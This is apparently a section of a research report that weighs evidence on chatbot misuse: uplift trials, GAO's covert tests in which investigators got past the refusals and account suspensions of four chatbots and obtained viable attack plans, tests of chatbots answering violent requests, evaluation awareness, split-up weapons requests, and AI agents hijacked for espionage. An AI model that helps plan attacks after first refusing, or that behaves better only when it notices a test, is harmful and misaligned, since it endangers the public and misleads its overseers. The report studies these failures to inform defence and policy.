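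No comparable trials on explosives, firearms or ordinary crime seem to have been published either, but Gupta and colleagues' list covers only CBRN weapons, so it cannot confirm this. For hacking, DFRLab ran a week of online games with four people in 2023.

Results from biology are a poor substitute for trials on crime and other weapons. Writing a fraudulent email takes no laboratory skill, so the computer trial is probably the closer guide for that task. Anyone building a device meets some of the practical difficulties that stopped most of the novices in the laboratory. A burglar needs fewer rare facts than a virologist and can practise on a cheap lock at home. A model might add little to what a burglar can already find, or it might save him a lot of planning, and neither trial can show which.

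## Covert tests of public chatbots

The participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models without the providers' safety classifiers. The public uses the full product, which combines refusal training, filters and account checks. To see how that product responds to someone with violent intentions, testers open ordinary accounts, ask for help with an attack and keep the replies. They don't tell the provider, so it can't treat them differently from its other customers.

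Secrecy may also keep the model from noticing the test. A model that recognises a situation as a test, which is called "evaluation awareness", may behave better than it normally would. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Secrecy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a request for a bomb plan could look like a test whoever sends it.

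### Four platforms, two scenarios

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) gives the results of an audit that Senator Maggie Hassan requested to learn how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or cause economic harm. The agency chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After consulting experts, it selected two scenarios, a bombing with many victims and an attack on the electrical grid to damage the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled each platform with a random letter, so readers cannot tell which company's product created which plan.

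Random assignment was less useful here than in the trials of uplift. It kept the investigators from pairing a chatbot with the scenario they expected it to fail, but each chatbot faced only one scenario, so nobody can tell whether a result reflects the chatbot or the scenario.

The investigators posed as ordinary users. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around these measures each time, using techniques that GAO calls common but does not describe. Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours, and all four plans named specific targets. The two bombing plans gave an exact date and time, one of the grid plans suggested a season, and the other left the timing open.

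One of the platforms in the grid scenario first refused to explain how to acquire materials and then explained it, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A late suspension can only prevent further help, and deleting an answer does little once the user has copied it.

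### Checking the plans

The agency checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, who also advised it on which parts it could test safely. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had read one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. Experts also thought the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

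The investigators altered some of these checks for safety and did not test some of the instructions. They called the plans "largely viable" and added that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond the information in them. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) similarly describes the chatbots' safeguards as one defence among several, but says most of the others are unfinished.

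Some of the output was wrong. One map had misplaced roads, one plan overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets, and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the grid scenario had minor problems, while the two in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. But only the bombing plans gave exact dates, so the mistaken date seems to come from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device.

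Errors like these would not stop every attacker. The investigators found some of the errors by visiting the sites, and an attacker could do the same, although each visit would take time and might get him noticed.

### Hours instead of weeks

CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the details the chatbots gave "were not novel" and that many are on the internet. The agency was more concerned about speed, because plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the audit, attributes the speed to the chatbots combining existing information into a plan. The agency also thought chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

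The hours spent with a chatbot were measured, but "weeks or months" is an estimate because nobody drew up the same plans without one. Anthropic objected to the lack of such a baseline. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside its remit. That is a reasonable answer for a test of safeguards, but the claim about speed still has little support.

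The estimate of weeks may still be right, even though OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 saved them only several hours of research in some cases. GPT-4 was a much weaker model, and those testers were looking up answers rather than assembling a whole plan.

The 12 hours also cover only the time it took to get the information. An attacker who wanted to verify it would need more time, and could not realistically ask a bomb squad commander to check it.

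### Too few trials and too many authors

Anthropic also objected to any comparison of the four platforms, because GAO had not tested them with the same scenario. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. The agency also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results described a single point in time.

Four successes in four attempts are still informative about the platforms as a group. If investigators like these succeed on each platform with probability s, and the attempts are independent, they will succeed on all four with probability

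s × s × s × s = s⁴.

If s is 0.47, this is about 5 per cent. A success rate much below a half would therefore make GAO's result surprising. The calculation treats the four platforms as equally hard to get past, which they may not be. It also gives little information about any one platform, because a chatbot that resisted nine out of ten such attempts would still fail a single test one time in ten.

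OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside sources and GAO's analysis. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. According to MeriTalk, GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

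Estimates of uplift depend heavily on which details came from the chatbot and which from the investigators. If an investigator filled a gap from professional knowledge, a beginner might have got stuck at that point, and the finished plan would overstate how much the chatbot could help him. The source of each detail matters less for judging the safeguards, which failed if the chatbot's own contribution was harmful, whatever the investigators added.

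Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings. CBS News reports that the company did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In its letter, which Scripps News quotes, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and possibly improve its safeguards. GAO had withheld the prompts from the public because other people might copy them. Walsh told Cybernews that the agency had debated whether to release the research at all. Keeping the prompts secret is prudent, but it means independent researchers cannot repeat the test.

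### Older models and OpenAI's rerun

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made considerable safety improvements since the test, including with its GPT-6 models, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was probably not the most cautious model Google offered, since it refused fewer harmful requests than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Jordan's later tests.

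OpenAI offered some evidence for this by reviewing 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and sending the same requests to GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and FedScoop reports that GPT-6 Astra refused all three of those requests. Nobody outside the company has checked these results.

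Three responses out of 325 is less than 1 per cent, yet GAO still got a usable plan. Walsh said that a company he did not name had made a similar count, covering more than 300 of the agency's prompts. About a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something safer than the user had asked for. By this count, almost none of the answers were harmful. Either a handful of bad answers was enough, or the investigators built part of the plan from answers that the company considered harmless. In both cases, the average response is a poor guide to what a persistent user can collect.

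Replaying old requests is also an easier test than facing a new attempt. When ChatGPT refused a request in the spring, the investigators could change their approach. A fixed list of requests cannot adapt to the refusals of a newer model. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra refused 99 per cent of the harmful requests from someone who kept trying. If each of 325 attempts had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

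1 − 0.99³²⁵ ≈ 0.96.

Even if the model refused 99.9 per cent of requests, the probability would be about 28 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and one answer is seldom a whole plan. But they show why a large rise in refusals on old requests may bring a smaller gain in protection against a determined person.

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak, either. OpenAI found and disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, as thezvi reports. A claim of improvement therefore needs a new test for each release. By the time GAO's audit ended in October 2026, at least one of the companies had replaced the models GAO tested. As long as companies release models this quickly, any careful outside test will face the same objection,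 that its results may not apply to current models.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, applies different moderation policies to different users, and it said that the paid US accounts in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Someone with a free account abroad might therefore meet stricter safeguards. An attacker in the United States could pay for a subscription, though this might make him easier to trace.

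Anthropic told the agency that it designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes any one of them can fail. Google cited a policy that bars users from generating content that encourages dangerous activities, but that policy will do little to stop someone already planning a bombing.

### The same questions to ten chatbots

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had run a broader test in November and December 2025. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland, ran nine violent scenarios on ten chatbots, with two prompts in each, and collected 720 responses.

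Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Perplexity and Meta AI helped with planning in nearly every exchange, while Claude refused 68 per cent of the requests. If the responses were divided equally, Claude refused about 49 of 72. The usual margin of error for Claude's refusal rate would then be about 11 percentage points either way if the responses were independent. The true margin is probably wider because many responses were to the same few prompts, but chance can hardly explain the gap between Claude and the two most compliant chatbots.

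The testers scored discouragement separately from practical help, so a chatbot could withhold help without saying anything against the attack. Claude actively discouraged violence in most of its refusals, and so in at least a third of all its responses. Engadget put the average for the ten chatbots at 12 per cent. If each chatbot counts equally, the other nine averaged less than 10 per cent.

Results like these depend heavily on what counts as practical help. A street address and instructions for a weapon are both useful to someone planning an attack, but anyone can find the address on a map. A high rate of help therefore shows that a chatbot often continued with violent requests, but not how much closer the user came to being able to carry out an attack.

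Because the chatbots faced the same scenarios, this test allows a comparison between them that GAO's does not. It also casts doubt on Walsh's claim, made in a GAO video interview quoted by FedScoop, that current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question. A chatbot indeed cannot tell a locksmith from a burglar when both send the same words. But in these scenarios, one chatbot refused about two thirds of the requests while two others refused hardly any. Since each chatbot had much the same information, much of the difference must come from how the companies had trained and filtered their products.

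The testers' supposed age of 13 should have made refusal easier, because a child is unlikely to be asking for work, as a security guard or an engineer might, and a provider can reasonably set stricter limits for children. An adult who sent the same requests might have got more help, at least from a chatbot that took the user's age into account. All the results are from 2025, so they do not show how the same products behave now.

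### Two accounts, two results

In April 2026, the magazine Mother Jones found that treatment could differ even between two new accounts, only one of which met resistance.

The result illustrates how inconsistent safeguards can be, but two accounts cannot show how often this happens. If a chatbot resists a given approach with probability q, two independent attempts will have different outcomes with probability

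2q(1 − q).

This is 50 per cent when q is 0.5 and 18 per cent when q is 0.9. Mother Jones could therefore have seen the same contrast with a chatbot that usually resists or with one that resists half the time. A small change in wording, or an update between the two attempts, could also have produced it. Jordan's repeated requests are better evidence about chance because he sent identical text each time. But his requests were harmless, so his figures may not apply to violent requests.

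Inconsistent answers favour the attacker, who can open another account after a refusal. If each new account has a 30 per cent chance of getting the answer he wants, and the attempts are independent, four accounts give him a 76 per cent chance of getting it at least once. Each new account starts with no history, so the provider cannot consider the earlier refusals unless it can link the accounts.

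### Testers and ordinary users

The two larger tests put different kinds of pressure on the chatbots.

| | GAO | CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 4 | 10 |
| Tester's supposed identity | Ordinary user | 13-year-old |
| Violent purpose | Disguised at least some of the time | Part of the scenario |
| Persistence | Up to 12 hours, continuing after refusals | Two prompts in each scenario |
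| Who judged the answers | Investigators and outside experts | The researchers |
| Same scenarios for every chatbot | No | Yes |

GAO tested what a patient, experienced adult can get from a chatbot by hiding their purpose. If all 325 responses that OpenAI reviewed came from one test of less than 12 hours, the investigators sent a request about every two minutes. Few people would keep that up out of curiosity, but someone preparing an attack might. The result shows that the safeguards on these products could fail under sustained pressure, but not how often they fail or whether a beginner could have done the same.

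The CNN test is closer to what an angry or impulsive person might type without preparation. It measured how often the chatbots helped in nine violent scenarios that the researchers chose. Real users send a different mix of requests, and many would stop after one refusal or never ask for a target. The 720 responses therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of everyday conversations in which a chatbot helps to plan an attack.

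The two tests also defined failure differently. GAO's experts judged whether a plan would work, which is a demanding standard, but the investigators had contributed to the plans. The researchers in the CNN test avoided that problem by scoring the chatbots' own responses, but a response can count as help in such a test without being accurate or sufficient for an attack.

These tests mainly provide evidence about σ in Amer and colleagues' formula for expected loss, which is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer. They do not measure α, the share of uses that come from attackers. They also do not measure λ, the damage an answer does, because nobody acted on the plans. Estimating α or λ would require evidence from real cases.

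Neither test measured over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every question about crowds, buildings or electricity would have given no harmful help to either group of testers, but it would also have refused to help a security guard plan how to evacuate a concert hall safely.

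## Records of real misuse

Cases of people using chatbots to cause harm become known in two ways. Companies that run the models search their own logs for misuse and publish some of what they find. Police and courts learn about a suspect's chats from a seized phone or laptop, or from the provider. A company can read the conversation but seldom knows what the user did next. Police, who know what the suspect did, usually see the conversation only after the crime, and only if someone looks for it.

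### What offenders ask for

Much of the recorded misuse is ordinary writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers romance scams, fake lawyers and covert political campaigns. One romance scam operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). The scammers used ChatGPT for logos, advertising, pictures of nonexistent women, love messages and tax advice. OpenAI estimated that they might be defrauding hundreds of people a month. Other scammers posed as lawyers to people who had already lost money to fraud, and used ChatGPT to make fake bar membership cards. Anthropic (2025) had described similar cases the previous August, including a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service that supplied fake identities.

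A filter would have little reason to flag a request for a dating logo or a tax question. Refusing the openly harmful part of a project may not stop it either. Infobae reports that a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help polishing status reports on the same campaign, so the refusal had apparently not ended it. The wider operation also used DeepSeek and Qwen models that it ran itself.

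A Russian group that ran a false think tank in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see the group use its models to write campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A model that drafts such reports saves a harmful project some office work, even though the text it writes is harmless.

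Hackers ask for more technical help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what each account did with Claude.

| Purpose | Share of accounts (%) |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious programs | 67 |
| Disguising files or code | 65 |
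| Collecting data from a computer | 56 |
| Weakening security tools | 55 |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5 |

*An account can appear in several rows.*

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack. Few used it to move through a network they had already entered, and those who did had the highest risk scores on average.

### How much the models added

In January 2025, Google found that its Gemini model let hackers work faster and in greater volume but did not give them new kinds of attack, according to КУПУЙ!'s *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says* (2025). By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious programs in active use that relied on AI to change their behaviour as they ran. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully automated attack against a real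 target, as Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Two months later, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) described Google's discovery of a system that, with no human involved, turned newly published software fixes into attacks on real sites that had not yet installed them.

Even that was a faster version of something hackers already did. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says that attackers mostly still go after known faults that haven't been fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Speed alone can matter a great deal. A firm that takes a week to install fixes is fairly safe if attackers need a month to exploit a fault, but not if they need a day.

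The damage this has done is harder to measure. Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on faults that had no repair yet, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may explain part of the rise, but the count doesn't show how much. Many AI-written attack programs also fail. After the makers of the PHP programming language repaired two faults in October, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared online but did not work. Security staff still had to check each one.

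Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim about skill, arguing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one of its cases, criminals took login data belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic's judgments of how much AI helped the criminals in its cases are informed estimates, because nobody carried out the same crimes without a model for comparison.

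Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the offender's apparent intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They think offenders are moving towards riskier activity, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

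Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose half of all offenders are higher-risk throughout the year, and Anthropic catches 50 per cent of the lower-risk ones in both halves. If it catches 25 per cent of the higher-risk offenders in the first half, they make up a third of the accounts it bans. If it catches 64 per cent of them in the second half, they make up 56 per cent of bans, although the mix of offenders has not changed. There is no evidence that detection improved this much, but the published shares cannot rule it out.

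Some of the most serious misuse in Anthropic's September report involved weapons. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket projects. The group split the work across separate conversations so that no single request revealed the whole plan, exploiting the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. Claude's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others. A test launch of one rocket apparently failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon.

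### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. It traced the activity to a group that had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state.

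Guru and colleagues describe how the group divided the work between people and the agent. People set the aims, and the agent looked for weak points, broke in, collected passwords and keys, and used them to reach further systems, adapting when it met something unexpected. The agent also sorted and packaged the stolen material, but people directed the final download. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

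The attack used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Many of the group's tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. The group's advantage came from software that let the agent carry out one step after another without waiting for instructions. A safeguard that looks for unusual requests could therefore miss such an attack. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions.

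Only Anthropic holds the full logs, so outsiders largely have to rely on its account of how much the agent did by itself. In later cases, Google found comparable systems on servers that attackers had left open to the internet, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible.

### The cases in GAO's cybersecurity assessment

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) concludes that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. One of its two examples from that year is a widespread attack in February, in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services and got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. Anyone with those passwords could have got in, so the AI services probably contributed more to the scale of the attack than to its method.

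In June, investigators found that someone had built a laboratory in which AI agents tried malicious code against various security products and reported which versions escaped detection. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rewrote a program during live operations whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

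GAO took both of its examples from industry reporting, so unlike its covert tests of chatbots, they are not independent evidence and share any biases in the companies' own reports.

### Finding and closing accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Other cases begin outside the provider's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-written posts on social media and led to a fake institute with a website of copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Google also learns about attacks from Mandiant, its security firm, which investigates break-ins for the victims.

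The companies generally close the accounts they describe, but the number of closures is a poor guide to the number of offenders. Anthropic's 832 accounts are only the banned ones about which it had enough detail, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) counts cases rather than accounts, and lists ten. One offender can also hold many accounts. According to unwire.hk, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fake accounts to pass its customers' requests to Claude.

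Offenders also use other people's access to models. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal worked for about three weeks with a stolen key, a code that lets a program use a model at the owner's expense. Anyone who traces such misuse through the log is led first to the victim of the theft. Google reports a trade in such access, and some victims have incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

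Closing an account does not remove what the user has already built. Unwire.hk reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes he had links to the country's security service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

### Two violent cases

On 1 January 2025, a US special-forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. Las Vegas police said a few days later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI responded that the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal acts. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention any alert on the account before the explosion.

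The sheriff said he knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. The case shows that the soldier used ChatGPT, but not that it made him more capable of building the device. With his training, he could probably have found the same facts in other ways, though the answers may have saved him time, and the warnings did not change his mind.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a school, and then herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it without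 telling the police.

The suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's staff debated whether the posts pointed to a real threat. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and the force said it was reviewing the suspect's devices and online activity, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

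The first public statements covered the flag and the ban but not ChatGPT's replies, so it is unclear whether those replies encouraged her, discouraged her or made no difference. Describing a shooting also differs from asking how to carry one out. Based on what the company and the police said in February, the case is better evidence about warning signs than about harmful assistance.

### When to tell the police

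At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred users to the police only for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It had not identified credible or imminent planning in this case, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). After the shooting, Canada's federal government pressured the company. On 26 February, OpenAI said that policy changes it had already made would have led it to refer the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

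The argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that a ban alone protects only the provider. A banned user can move to another chatbot, where the company that noticed the danger can no longer see what happens. Police, unlike the company, can check whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a school. They might also have other reports about the same person that mean little until someone puts them together.

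One argument against a lower threshold for referring users to the police is that most of the people referred could be harmless. Suppose that a provider flags 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and that 5 of their owners will attack someone. With a low threshold, reviewers might recognise 4 of the 5 but also refer 5 per cent of the others, so the police would get about 504 names, including 4 future attackers. With a stricter threshold, they might recognise only 1 of the 5 and wrongly refer 10 people. OpenAI's statement that its new policy would have caught the Tumbler Ridge messages concerns a single attacker, and does not show how many harmless people the same policy would refer to the police.

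Those people would include novelists, players of violent games and teenagers who write down fantasies they will never act on. A visit from armed officers can frighten or even endanger them. People also tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell a doctor. If they expect a company to pass these on, some people with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and the chatbot then can't talk them out of violence or suggest that they get help.

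Referral across borders is also difficult because police forces differ in how they use the names they receive. A rule that helps the RCMP prevent a shooting could help another country's police find a dissident who wrote angrily about a minister. Several of the surveillance systems in Anthropic's report served governments that wanted this kind of information.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well reviewers can recognise a real threat, and nobody can work that out from one case known to have ended in murder. They would need a record of all the accounts a provider flagged, including the many whose owners did nothing. A company that knew its error rates would still have to decide how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one attack.

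### What the records miss

Companies can report only what they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Its reports therefore probably overstate how sophisticated the average offender is, while omitting offenders skilled enough to escape notice. Companies may also have a commercial motive to publish cases that make them look vigilant and their models look powerful to customers, rather than cases they overlooked for a year.

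Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with any provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, noted that offenders increasingly seemed to use several models, so a company that catches an offender may see only part of what they did. The attack system that Google described in November 2026 used both commercial and local models. Google learned about it because the operator had left a server exposed, so a more careful operator would not have appeared in the report.

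Police records have different gaps. They cover people who were caught or who died in the act, and mainly those whose crimes were serious enough for investigators to search a phone. People who gave up after a refusal or a warning leave no police record, so these files include cases where safeguards failed but hardly any where they worked.

The published cases also lack a count of similar harmless conversations. Suppose that police examined the phones of 100 burglars and found that 40 had asked a chatbot about locks. If 40 out of 100 ordinary householders had done the same, the questions would be no sign of burglary. If only 5 had, the questions would be a useful clue, but they still would not show that the answers had helped anyone break in.
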